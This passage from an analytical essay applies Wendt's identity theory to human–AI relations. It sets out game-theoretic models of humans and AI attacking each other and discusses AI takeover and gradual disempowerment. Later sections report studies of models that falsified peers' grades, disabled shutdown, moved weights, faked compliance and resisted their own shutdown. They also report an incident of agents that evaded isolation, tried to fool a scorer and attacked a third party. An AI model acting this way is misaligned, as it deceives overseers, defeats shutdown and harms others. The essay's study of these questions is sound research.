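Wendt expects this process to go further where contact is dense, and to weaken as the number of parties rises and their ties become thinner. Most users have only thin ties to any AI system. The densest ties are between a developer and its own models, so by this reasoning a change of identity would most likely start there.

### Who depends on whom

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, point out that AI systems need computing power to pursue any goal, and that humans own all the computers. People also make the chips, supply the electricity and keep the cooling running. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, a draft forum post that builds on their work, estimates that without human maintenance the hardware would begin to degrade within days. Humans decide how long a system stays in use, too. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI announced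 that it was retiring GPT-4o and three other models from ChatGPT.

People depend on AI systems too, though less completely. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) lists negotiation, financial advice and customer service among the jobs that chatbots already do. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that AI may affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies, and that in roughly half of these it may carry out key tasks that people do now. These are signs of sensitivity, but vulnerability is harder to judge. A firm can usually switch to another company's model or hire people again, though hiring gets more expensive once the staff who knew the work have left.

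The relationship between humans and AI systems is currently closer to dependence than to interdependence. If it ended tomorrow, people would face serious disruption, but no AI system would run at all. How much an AI system would lose depends on what it identifies with. A vulnerable party also has little choice but to accept the other's influence. An AI system's good behaviour while it depends completely on people is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave if it depended on them less.

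This imbalance may not last. Salib and Goldstein observe that humans are still better at handling physical objects and AI systems at digital work, but they do not expect this division to persist long, given the money going into robots, drones and self-driving cars. As AI systems need people less for physical work, people are handing more of their own work to AI. These two trends could make the dependence more equal for a while and then reverse the imbalance. The kind of mutual dependence that Wendt's mechanism needs might therefore be temporary.

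### A game in which both sides attack

Salib, a legal scholar, and Goldstein, a philosopher, ask what would happen if companies built misaligned AI systems that could match humans at most work and carry out long plans. They assume these systems would be moderately powerful, meaning they might well escape or defeat human control but would run a real risk by trying. They model the situation as a game in which humans and AI systems can each attack or ignore the other. Attacking means permanently disempowering the other side, which for humans includes shutting a system down or retraining it. A side that ignores the other leaves it alone and pursues its own goals. The humans' payoff comes first in each cell.

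| | AI systems attack | AI systems ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If the AI systems ignore humans, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. If the AI systems attack, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. Attacking is therefore the dominant strategy for humans, since it is better whatever the AI systems do. The same reasoning holds for the AI systems. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000 each by ignoring each other, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

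The dilemma depends on the order of the payoffs, not their exact size. Salib and Goldstein derive this order by assuming that a winner can use whatever the loser would have used, that fighting destroys some of it, and that striking is better than having to defend. They think today's law makes the dilemma worse. A misaligned system wastes its owner's resources, so the owner has good reason to replace it and can count on the police and courts to help. The owner keeps the benefit of shutting it down, while everyone the system might retaliate against shares the risk.

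They acknowledge that other games might fit the situation, and they use the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. One can also doubt the payoff of 0 for an AI system that people retrain or replace. That payoff assumes the system minds being retrained or replaced, and Hao and Ho's experiments suggest that a small amount of training can change whether it does. In the game's best joint outcome, the two sides merely ignore each other, which is well short of friendship.

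### How much concern would be enough

Using the distinction between given and effective payoffs, we can ask how much each side would have to care about the other to end this dilemma. The calculation below is only an illustration, which applies Wendt's idea to Salib and Goldstein's numbers and is not one they make themselves. Suppose each side adds to its own payoff a share *w* of the other's. With *w* = 0 we have the original game, and with *w* = 1 each side counts the other's payoff as much as its own. The effective payoffs for one side are then as follows.

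| | The other attacks | The other ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1,000 + 1,000*w* | 5,000 |
| Ignore | 5,000*w* | 3,000 + 3,000*w* |

If the other side attacks, ignoring is the better reply when 5,000*w* exceeds 1,000 + 1,000*w*, which means *w* must be above 1/4. If the other side ignores, ignoring is the better reply when 3,000 + 3,000*w* exceeds 5,000, which means *w* must be above 2/3.

When *w* is below 1/4, attack still dominates, so a little concern for the other side does not change what either does. Between 1/4 and 2/3, the game becomes chicken, in which each side prefers to attack if the other will give way and to give way if the other will attack. The two stable outcomes are a takeover by one side and a takeover by the other. In a third equilibrium, neither side knows what the other will do, and each attacks with probability (2 − 3*w*)/(1 + *w*). If *w* is 1/2, each attacks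 with probability 1/3. The probability is then 4/9 that they leave each other alone, 4/9 that one side takes over, and 1/9 that they fight.

Above 2/3, ignoring dominates and the conflict disappears. But a side that cares this much would not fight back even if the other were destroying it, because the other's payoff of 5,000 would matter more to it than what it could save by fighting. This much concern is close to what Wendt calls engulfment.

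One-sided concern is worse. Suppose humans have a *w* of 0.3 and the AI systems have a *w* of 0. The AI systems attack no matter what humans do. Humans value fighting back at 1,300 and giving in at 1,500, so they give in, and their given payoff is 0. If they had cared less, they would have fought and kept 1,000. This is a simple version of the fear that Wendt thinks self-restraint has to remove.

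The illustration holds *w* fixed, whereas Wendt's theory is about how concern grows. It also makes each side value everything the other wants. One can care about a neighbour's security without sharing all of the neighbour's goals, and a misaligned AI system may want things that people find worthless or harmful.

### How dependence changes the game

Less concern would be needed if the given payoffs favored cooperation more, and closer economic ties might have that effect. *From Conflict to Coexistence* examines two versions of this idea.

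In the first, AI systems manage supply chains and help run the power grid, but humans still operate the power plants and data centres. Each side now gets 3,500 from peace. Humans would get only 3,000 from attacking a peaceful AI system, since they would destroy something they use, so they no longer want to strike first. The AI system would still get 4,000 from a successful attack on peaceful humans, and attacking remains its dominant move. Humans can work this out and attack too, which leaves both with 500.

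In the second version, AI systems rely heavily on human labour to maintain and expand their data centres, and humans have grown rich on what AI produces. Each side gets 4,000 from peace, while a side that attacks alone gets 3,000 if it is the AI system and 2,000 if it is humans. Each side now prefers peace if it expects peace and prefers to attack if it expects an attack, which game theorists call a stag hunt. On these numbers, humans should hold back unless they think the chance of an AI attack is above 80%, and the AI system should hold back unless it thinks the chance of a human attack is above 67%. The post gets similar figures for a game between an AI system and a state, and interprets them as a sign of a strong bias toward conflict. The figures make more sense as thresholds, and high thresholds favour peace because each side can be quite suspicious of the other and still do better by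 waiting.

Dependence can also replace some of the concern that the AI system needed in the earlier illustration. In the original game, it needed a *w* above 2/3 to spare peaceful humans. In the first of these two versions, just over 1/7 is enough, and in the second, zero is enough.

The post's numbers are assumptions, so they show what could happen but not how likely it is. The post models a system that at first depends on the laboratory that built it. At that stage, the system's payoff from attacking a peaceful laboratory is 1,500, far below the 4,000 from peace. Once the system can find computing power and partners elsewhere, the payoff from the same attack rises to 5,000, and attacking is again the dominant strategy. The chance for cooperation therefore disappears as the system becomes less dependent on the laboratory.

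### Contract, property and tort rights

Salib and Goldstein propose changing the payoffs by law. They first consider a right not to be shut down or retrained without need, and find it too weak. Humans could still make AI systems work for them, though less harshly, which in their example leaves an obedient AI system with 1,500 and humans with 3,500. The AI system then gets more from obeying than from rebelling. But if a lone attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such arrangement would work, because an AI system needs more than 1,000 to obey and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer the arrangement to leaving AI systems alone. Humans also give something up whenever they honour such a right, so AI systems would have reason to doubt that it would last.

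Contracts, by contrast, can leave both sides better off. In a small trade with no courts, the buyer gains by not paying and the seller by not delivering, so they don't trade and each gets a payoff of 1. If courts enforce the deal, both keep to it and each gets 3. An AI system might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it likes. It would also need property rights, or its owner could take what it earned. And it would need tort rights, which let someone sue over harm, or people could threaten to destroy it unless it accepted their terms. Corporations already have contract, property and tort rights.

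A trade earns each side only 3, while a lone attack earns the attacker 5,000, but the parties can trade repeatedly and an attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than from a lone attack. At that point the prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt, in which peace is the best outcome for both sides but mutual attack is still possible.

This depends on how long each side expects the trade to last. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the lower value that parties put on later gains, and say that including it would generally just mean more rounds. That seems to understate the problem. If each trade has the same small chance of being the last, the expected value of all future trade is 3 divided by that chance, which exceeds 5,000 only if the chance is below 0.06%. Above that, no number of rounds is enough. With one trade a day, each side would have to believe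 that the relationship has less than about a 20% chance of ending within a year. The figures are schematic, but a system that expects its owner to replace it next year has little future trade to lose.

The courts are another difficulty. Salib and Goldstein accept that humans and AI systems could not simply sign a contract not to attack each other, because after a successful attack nobody would be left to sue. On survival, then, the two sides would still be under anarchy. Small contracts are enforceable, but humans run the courts, so an AI system would have to trust judges from the other side.

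Contract rights also don't require either side to care about the other, since they change the given payoffs and leave *w* at zero. Wendt would expect enough trade to raise *w* eventually, and Salib and Goldstein cite some evidence from humans that fits this. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded have less conflict between the two groups today. It is unknown whether trade would change an AI system's goals in the same way.

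### Whether humans would still have something to sell

Trade can keep the peace only while humans have something that AI systems want. Salib and Goldstein argue that comparative advantage could make this true even after AI systems become better than humans at every task. A party has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less by doing the task than the other party would.

Suppose that in an hour of computing time an AI system can either produce 100 units of research or use robots to maintain 10 server racks. In an hour, a person can either produce 1 unit of research or maintain 2 racks. The AI system is better at both, but maintaining 2 racks would take it 12 minutes, enough time to produce 20 units of research. Both therefore gain if the AI system hires the person to maintain the 2 racks for between 1 and 20 units of research. If it gives the person 8 units, the AI system is 12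 units better off and the person 7.

This compares trade with no trade. An AI system strong enough to overpower people has a third option, which is to take the resources that keep them alive. If the land and electricity that support the person for that hour could instead run the AI system for 6 minutes, taking them would yield 10 units of research, less than the 12 it gains from trade, so trade would still be better. If they could run it for 18 minutes, taking them would yield 30 units, more than it could gain from trade even if the person worked for nothing. Leaving aside any losses from a fight, taking the resources becomes better than trade above about 7 minutes if the wage is 8, and above 12 minutes if the wage is zero.

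Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this problem. They write that if energy is the resource that limits an AI system, its incentive is to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They are more hopeful if the limit is chips, because people can live without advanced chips, and the resources that support a person would then give the AI system almost no extra running time. That is right in the short run, but over a longer period factories turn energy and materials into more chips, so the two limits are hard to separate.

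Salib and Goldstein also say that humans will keep a comparative advantage as AI systems become more capable. In the example, how useful the person remains to the AI system depends on which of its capabilities improves. If the AI system doubles its research output, the person's hour of maintenance becomes worth 40 units to it instead of 20. If it instead learns to maintain 40 racks an hour, the person saves it only 3 minutes, worth 5 units, and the 6 minutes' worth of resources would be more useful to it than the person. Humans would still have a comparative advantage at maintenance, but it would no longer protect them. Salib and Goldstein suggest that the law could forbid AI systems from improving at some of the tasks where humans are still better. This would keep human labour useful, but people would have to go without what better AI would have produced.

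### Losing influence without an attack

Humans could also lose their position without any attack. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that incremental progress in AI, without a single great breakthrough or an AI system with hostile goals, could end in an existential catastrophe by eroding human influence over the systems that run society. These systems serve people partly because people control them deliberately, for example by voting, and partly because they need human work and thought, since a firm needs staff and a state needs taxpayers. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.

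In Wendt's terms, institutions have been vulnerable to the loss of the people they serve, and AI would remove that vulnerability. This is a problem for Salib and Goldstein because trade could speed up the process. Each task that people pay an AI system to do may leave them richer but also less needed. They might end up living well on what AI produces but have no say in how it is produced. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AI systems from investing in political influence or weapons. That would help against a system that sought power for itself, but less against firms and governments that stopped needing people.

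*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues without interruption while humans lose influence. This assumption needs a defence, because a gradual loss gives people time to notice it and, while they still have some influence, to slow down or change course. But a firm or state that slows down alone may lose out to its competitors, so people could see the problem clearly and still fail to stop it. The outcome depends heavily on whether they can act together, and *Gradual Disempowerment* itself lists international coordination among the requirements for prevention.

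### How people treat AI partners in games

Experiments can partly show whether people would use their advantage over a cooperative AI system. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States. Each person played one game once, with either a human or an AI partner. In the trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player chooses either 70 points each or 100 points for themselves and none for the first player. The researchers had the AI partner cooperate as often as human players did.

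Second players in the United States whose partner had trusted them returned the trust 75% of the time if the partner was human and 34% of the time if it was an AI. In Japan the figures were 66% and 56%, a difference that could be due to chance. Fear of betrayal can't explain the American result, because these players already knew that their partner had cooperated. Americans who had exploited an AI partner rated their guilt at 0.7 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 2.5 in Japan.

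The gap was smaller in the prisoner's dilemma. Americans cooperated with 49% of human partners and 36% of AI partners, while people in Japan treated the two almost identically. The Japanese data are from 2021, before most people had talked to a capable chatbot, and the American data are older.

*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports less exploitation. When people saw only anonymous results for their whole group, the group's behaviour predicted how much they cooperated, but the label "AI" or "human" did not. In a prisoner's dilemma, only about 10–20% of people defected while expecting their partner to cooperate.

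These studies offer little evidence about lasting relationships. Anwar and Georgalos came closer in 2026, when they had 234 participants play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against the language model GPT-5.2. After each round there was an 80% chance of another. Without conversation, people cooperated in 49% of rounds. One chat before the first round raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round added less than a percentage point. When people could chat before every round, they cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with another person, although this gap was no longer clear in the last three games.

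The large effect of a single chat fits Wendt's view that talk can build trust before anyone has acted. The AI also made trust easy by opening with cooperation in at least nine games out of ten. When cooperation broke down, the human had almost always defected first.

About 40% of the participants who chatted with the AI before every round played as if they would always cooperate, against 15% of those with a human partner. This may reflect some identification with the AI, but the AI defected so rarely that the experiment can't distinguish people who would always cooperate from people who would have retaliated. Self-interest is also enough to explain the cooperation. Against a partner that answers one defection by never cooperating again, steady cooperation earns an expected 150 points, and defecting from the start earns 105.

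A test of concern has to remove the future gains from cooperating. Karpus and colleagues' single games do this, and most American participants in them took the money. The two experiments differ in too many ways, including the country and the kind of AI, for a firm comparison. But together they suggest that people often cooperate with an AI partner because they gain from it, and that some would stop if they no longer gained.

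### When dependence breeds fear

Closer dependence also gives each party more reason to fear exploitation. In Wendt's account, parties that can rely only on themselves respond by limiting their dependence and worrying about who gains more. He thinks states mostly overcome this fear because they live in a Lockean culture and know that others have little wish to exploit them fully. AI systems have no such assurance about humans, and if Salib and Goldstein are right about future systems, humans won't have it about those systems either.

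The American results in the trust game suggest that a cooperative AI system can expect many people to take advantage of it without feeling guilty, which would be a bad sign for a system that depends on people for everything. A system that learned this from its training data might conclude that cooperation was unsafe, much as Kumar and colleagues' distrustful model did after training on accounts of exploitative users. There is also a danger on the human side, because people who expect to depend more on AI systems each year, while those systems depend less on them, have a reason to use their power before they lose it, and AI systems that foresee this have a reason to prepare.

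People can make themselves less vulnerable, for example by using several suppliers and keeping staff who can do the work without AI. This would reduce their fear and make them less tempted to shut down or attack AI systems suddenly. It would not reassure an AI system that still had no alternative to the people it depended on. Salib and Goldstein also suggest that humans could remain hard to attack by preparing a mechanism to cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. Fear of this might deter an AI system for as long as it needed new chips, but that fear would give it no reason to care about people and a strong reason to find another source of chips.

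## Common fate: what would harm both sides at once

Parties that don't depend on each other may still have reason to act together if the same thing threatens them both. Wendt calls this common fate. A common fate can also be good, as when many people receive money from a single lawsuit, but for states it is usually a danger. The danger may come from another party, as when Nazi Germany threatened the rest of Europe, or it may be physical, like the loss of the ozone layer.

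### How a danger makes a group

Common fate requires no contact between the parties, because a third party or an outside danger makes them a group. Wendt gives the example of Native American peoples, many of whom never dealt with one another. Europeans saw them all as savages and treated them accordingly, so they had a common fate whether or not they felt they had anything in common.

Realists, who explain international politics mainly through power and interest, use common threats to explain alliances. France and Russia went from hostility to alliance in 1893 because both feared Germany's growing power. Realists usually assume such allies stay self-interested and will leave when it suits them, as Italy left its alliance with Germany in 1915. Wendt accepts this is sometimes true, especially early on, but thinks other allies come to identify with each other.

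He finds part of an explanation in group selection, the theory that evolution can select among groups as well as individuals. Groups of altruists tend to beat groups of egoists because they act together more easily and need less policing. Within any one group, though, egoists do better because they receive help without giving any.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose there are two groups of 100. Each egoist leaves 1 + 2*p* descendants, where *p* is the share of altruists in its group, and each altruist leaves half a descendant fewer because it helps others.

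| | Altruists at the start | Altruists a generation later |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 of 100 (80%) | 168 of 220 (76%) |
| Group B | 20 of 100 (20%) | 18 of 130 (14%) |
| Both groups | 100 of 200 (50%) | 186 of 350 (53%) |

Altruists' share of the population falls within each group but rises overall, because the group with more of them grows faster. If the groups never mix and re-form, the egoists eventually take over both.

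Wendt concludes that the fact that altruism benefits a group does not explain how its members become altruistic. Inside a state, a government can teach people to identify with the whole, but under anarchy nobody can do this.

A developer might train many copies of an AI model together and reward them only for the team's result. Each adjustment would then change the weights that all the copies share, so no selfish copy could gain at the others' expense. Concern for the group could therefore develop more easily among copies than among states. Humans and AI systems have no common trainer, so the weakness of group selection still fully applies to them.

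Silent cooperation is also less likely to start under common fate than under interdependence, because the reason to cooperate comes from a third party and not from what the two sides do to each other. Many animals face common dangers without cooperating, so Wendt thinks somebody almost always has to describe the situation as a shared one. This is easy when an aggressor threatens to destroy two states at once, but much harder with a danger like global warming. In the early nineteenth century, the Native American leader Tecumseh travelled throughout the Ohio River Basin trying to convince other peoples that they faced the same fate at the hands of the whites and should band together. Such a persuader does not always appear, and even when one does, parties that distrust each other may stay apart, which lets an aggressor deal with them one at a time.

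### What a shared danger does to the incentive to attack

As our own illustration, we can add a common danger to Salib and Goldstein's original game, in which peace brings each side 3,000, a lone attack brings the attacker 5,000, and a fight brings each side 1,000. Suppose a third party threatens both sides. Together they can always hold it off, but a side that has destroyed or fought the other loses everything with probability *q*.

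Attacking a peaceful opponent is now worth 5,000(1 − *q*), which is less than the 3,000 from peace once *q* is above 40%. But if the other side attacks, fighting back is worth 1,000(1 − *q*), which is still more than the 0 from giving in, so the game has become a stag hunt. When *q* is 50%, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. When *q* is 60%, it should hold back unless it puts the chance of an attack above 71%. As Wendt would expect, the two sides still fear each other despite the shared danger.

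The other side's survival must also make the danger less likely or less harmful. If both sides would lose everything with the same probability whether or not they stayed at peace, all the payoffs would shrink by the same proportion and attacking would still dominate. An asteroid that nobody could deflect would clearly be a common fate, but it would give neither side a reason to spare the other.

### Which dangers humans and AI systems share

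No published study appears to have tested which dangers could give humans and AI systems a common fate. The table applies Wendt's definition to some candidates. Its last column addresses whether the danger would still be shared if AI systems could run and repair their own machines.

| Danger | Whom it would harm | How soon | Would copies of the weights help? | Still shared without human upkeep? |
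|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | People, and AI systems that lose data centres, power or chip factories | Minutes to months | A stored copy might survive, but somebody has to run it | Partly, since machines need no food or clean air |
| Pandemic | People directly, and AI systems if too few people can maintain the machines | Weeks for people, later for AI systems | No, because every copy needs a working machine | No |
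| Collapse of the power supply | Both | Almost at once for AI systems, hours to days for people | Yes if the failure is regional, no if it is global | Only if both still use the same grid |
| Collapse of the chip supply | AI systems, and people who rely on electronics | Years, as existing chips wear out | No, because the copies would compete for the remaining chips | Yes, unless AI systems have their own factories |
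| A hostile AI system | People, and any AI system whose computers it takes | Unknown, perhaps very fast | Perhaps, though the hostile system could itself be a copy | Yes |
| A company retiring a model | The model, if it identifies with something that ends, and users who rely on it | On the date the company sets | Yes, if the model identifies with its weights and the company keeps them | No, because people in general lose little |

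A pandemic is the clearest example of a common fate that can end. As long as people keep the machines running, a disease that kills enough of them also stops the AI systems, which gives an AI system with goals of its own a reason to help prevent it. Once robots can do the maintenance, the same disease harms only people, and an AI system that wanted the resources people use might gain from it. Robot maintenance would also make nuclear war less of a shared threat, but the change would be smaller because nuclear war destroys machines as well.

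Shortages are a weaker basis for friendship between humans and AI systems than they look. A blackout harms both sides, so both have an interest in restoring power. But if there is only enough electricity for the hospitals or the data centres, the shared danger makes the two sides rivals. A chip shortage could have a similar effect.

A hostile AI system seems the best candidate for a shared threat, and is the nearest equivalent to an aggressor who threatens two states at once. It could endanger both people and other AI systems, and would remain a danger after those systems stopped needing human upkeep. But it might not unite them. The hostile system might offer other AI systems better terms than people do. People might also be unable to tell which systems were on their side, particularly if the hostile one ran from the same weights as systems they used every day. They might then shut them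 all down, treating AI systems as one group much as Europeans treated Native Americans.

It is also unclear who could persuade the parties. People might reasonably discount an AI system's warning that "we are in this together", because the system would have an obvious interest in their believing it. Human leaders or experts would probably be more convincing to other humans. Developers could write the idea into a model's training text, and Tice and colleagues' results suggest that such text can affect how a model acts. But learning to repeat that it shares our fate would not give a model a common fate with us in Wendt's sense, which depends on whether the fate is in fact shared.

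### When humans are the danger

The fate in the last row of the table is one that AI systems share with each other, not with humans. Any company can retire its models, so models from different companies are in the same position even if they never interact. Wendt's mechanism could therefore unite AI systems, with humans as the third party.

Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested eight leading models as agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks on their own. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes the set-up. Each model worked for a fictional company, OpenBrain, either grading another AI agent or managing files that included that agent's weights. If the model did its job faithfully, the other agent would be shut down. Nobody asked the model to prevent this. The model also came across a record describing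 its past relationship with the other agent as cooperative, mixed or uncooperative.

All eight models sometimes protected the other agent by giving it false grades, disabling the shutdown mechanism, moving its weights to another server, or following instructions only when they thought people were watching. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a cooperative peer in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro moved a peer's weights in up to 97%. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually objected openly instead, refusing the task as unethical and arguing that its peer deserved an appeal.

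Common fate explains at most part of these rates. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's summary of *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Gemini 3 Flash tried to stop the shutdown of an uncooperative peer in only 15% of trials. The peer faced the same danger whether or not it had cooperated, so most of the effect must come from the record of cooperation, which is closer to Wendt's account of interdependence. The model doing the grading was not itself in danger, so it may have been reacting to another agent's fate without treating that fate as its own.

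Another result does connect the two. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism 31% of the time when it had information about a peer, compared with 1% when it did not. One reason that Gemini 3 Flash gave for avoiding its own shutdown was that the peer would be left without a partner.

In a similar experiment, researchers at the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford told agents to supervise another system and shut it down if necessary. The agents tried to prevent the shutdown in 38.3% of cases, according to *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов*, a Russian-language news report (AOinform, 2026). Some spoke of ethics or a right to self-defence. One compared shutdown to murder if it destroyed data tied to the other system's context, memory or identity. This condition suggests that the agent would object less to a shutdown that kept those data, much as Hao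 and Ho's models objected less to a replacement that kept what they identified with.

However, Stuttgarter Zeitung's *KI-Agenten sabotieren ihre eigene Abschaltung und sprechen von Mord* (2026), which introduces an interview with one of the researchers, Thilo Hagendorff, gives almost the same figure for agents that sabotaged *their own* shutdown. The two reports cannot both be right about what the 38% measures. If it measures agents protecting only themselves, it is not evidence that they form a group.

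### Whether this is solidarity

Potter and colleagues do not know why the models behaved this way. Kahn lists the explanations they consider: role-playing, copying patterns in the training data, a concept of harm that safety training has made too broad, and a real motive to preserve others. Fortune (2026) quotes them as suggesting "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents", or perhaps something like solidarity among AI systems.

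These last two explanations make different predictions. Models that identify with AI systems as a group should protect an AI peer more than a human in a similar position, while models that only dislike harming a colleague should protect both about equally. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication with several extensions, tested this by replacing the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. Across four models, protection of the human and the AI did not differ significantly.

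This is the best evidence so far against solidarity among AI systems, but it isn't conclusive. The replication used only 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and type of peer, which could miss a modest difference. Losing a job is also not the same as being shut down. Perhaps the models see retirement as a kind of dismissal, or perhaps they would protect a human more if the human's life were at stake. Still, protecting colleagues of both kinds favors friendship more than protecting only other AI systems would. Such protection remains a problem for the people in charge, who need accurate grades and a shutdown mechanism that works.

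The replication confirmed that models protect cooperative peers more than uncooperative ones in most scenarios, but the size of the effect was less stable. The results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original. Some results for Gemini 3 Flash, the source of the 99.7% figure, differed by more than 20 points, and Potter and colleagues also got different results when they reran that model with the same set-up.

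The extensions weaken the case that the behaviour is a bond that grows with intelligence. In the Qwen3.5 family, smaller models tended to protect peers more, although the decline with size was uneven. More reasoning increased protection in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. Confusion alone doesn't explain the behaviour either, because when Kimi K2.5 protected a peer, it almost always recognised the conflict with its instructions in its written reasoning and gave a justification.

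Developers may also find the tendency hard to remove. The replication followed one small model, OLMo-3-7B, through three stages of post-training. The total rate of protective behaviour hardly changed (16.3%, 17.5% and 15.1%), but the model moved weights less often and pretended to comply more often. Developers who tested only for moving weights could have mistaken this for progress.

The experimental set-up may also explain some of the results. Anintent's *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For* reports the criticism that the models may have recognised a simulation. It also quotes Potter's reply to people who read too much into the work: "We never argued the model has genuine peer-preservation motivation". In earlier research on self-preservation, Google DeepMind researchers found that models schemed mostly when the prompt stressed the importance of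 their goal, and hardly at all without that language. Dawn Song, who led the work on peer preservation, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language, so this objection does not apply to their work.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) distinguishes the claim that some AI systems resist shutdown in some situations from the claim that future systems will resist even where this would lead to catastrophe. It argues that experiments like the one by Schlatter and colleagues support the first claim, but that the second needs much more evidence. In that experiment, models answering a series of questions learned that asking for the next one would trigger their shutdown, and some found ways to keep going. But for twelve of the models, the paper argues, most of the results could count as evidence against widespread resistance. The same distinction applies to groups, since a model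 inflating a colleague's grade falls far short of showing that AI systems would ally against humanity.

### Agents that took risks for a group

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 comes closer to common fate as Wendt describes it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied it for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research. OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents working on a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages. Around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to try to learn how the test was scored.

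Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete without breaking the rules. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating, so they looked for a general way to fool it. The agents had started out as strangers working on separate problems, and they became a group because they thought the scorer would judge them all in the same way. Some reacted with great excitement when they discovered messages from other agents.

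One agent also handed out hundreds of assignments and had others act as recruiters. The recruiters looked for agents with little computing budget left and pressed them to try experiments that would probably ruin their own task but teach the group something. One recruiter argued that the target had no score left to lose, while the result could save hundreds of others. i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) describes an agent that at first questioned whether the sacrifice was worth it, then went ahead after repeated encouragement.

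In the same report, Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University, offers three possible explanations. The agents may have given in to pressure because companies train AI systems to be agreeable. They may have absorbed examples of self-sacrifice from human writing. Finally, their training may have rewarded whole teams, in which losing one agent can help the rest. The last explanation has some support, because a researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases, but Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether this was the cause.

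The sacrifices were also smaller than they sound, because an agent that has almost run out of budget, or believes the scorer will fail it anyway, gives up little by helping. This may be why the incident looks so different from the experiment in which GPT-5.6 Sol almost never agreed to be discontinued for the benefit of a fork. Another possible reason is that about 95% of the agents involved ran on a different, internal model. Since nearly all of them were copies of one model, we also can't separate the effect of a shared fate from the effect of being alike.

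The group also did not fully overcome the fear of exploitation that Wendt expects under anarchy. Coordination sometimes broke down into conflict, and after cases of impersonation the agents developed a way to verify who had written a message. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, the version of the report on the forum LessWrong, describes at least one agent that refused to join because it judged the attack malicious. Wijk and colleagues had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the enormous record. They warn that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it studied, which could make the group look more impressive or better intentioned than it was.

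The agents did not see humans as their common enemy. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, agents that wanted to falsify their records said they were trying to fool the scorer, not people. But they knew the attack was out of bounds and unethical, and most of those active at the time joined it anyway, partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers. A group of AI systems can therefore harm people without any hostility towards them, because its members consider only each other's needs. If people then threatened the group, for example by shutting down all the copies because of what some had done, Wendt's reasoning suggests that the division between humans and AI systems could harden.

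### Whether AI unites humans

The same mechanism could work on the human side, with AI as the third party. Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020), in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, argue that thinking about robots makes the differences between people seem smaller. For example, Christians and Muslims disagree about religion, but both are flesh and blood, unlike robots. Jackson and colleagues tested this claim in six studies with 3,312 participants in total.

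In one of these, 323 people read a news article that said either that robots were increasingly taking human jobs or that this trend was largely a myth. They then answered questions about immigrants and people of another race, religion or sexual orientation. Those who read that robots were taking jobs named fewer of the four groups as unwanted neighbours, 0.38 on average against 0.59, and were less likely to say that such groups made them anxious. The effects were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and only just statistically significant. The study had no neutral condition, so perhaps the article that called the trend a myth made people less tolerant, rather than the other article making them more tolerant.

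In later studies in the series, people who received a subtler reminder of robots became more accepting of outsiders as leaders and family members. In an economic simulation, they also divided wages more equally between their own group and others. The last two studies suggest that the effect works through a feeling of closeness to all humans, as we would expect from Wendt's account of common fate.

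The first study is less convincing. It reports that people who were more anxious about robots were less prejudiced. But before the main analysis, the researchers adjusted each person's answers relative to that person's own average. That adjustment alone can produce a negative relation, because someone who scores above their average on one question has to score below it on others.

Other research suggests the opposite. Xu, Zhang and Yu (2024), in *Perceived Robot Threat Reduces Prosocial Tendencies*, found across eight studies that people who saw robots as a threat were less inclined to help others, mainly those outside their own group. The Association for Psychological Science reports that seven of twelve studies by Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz supported a link between seeing automation as a threat to jobs and viewing immigrants negatively.

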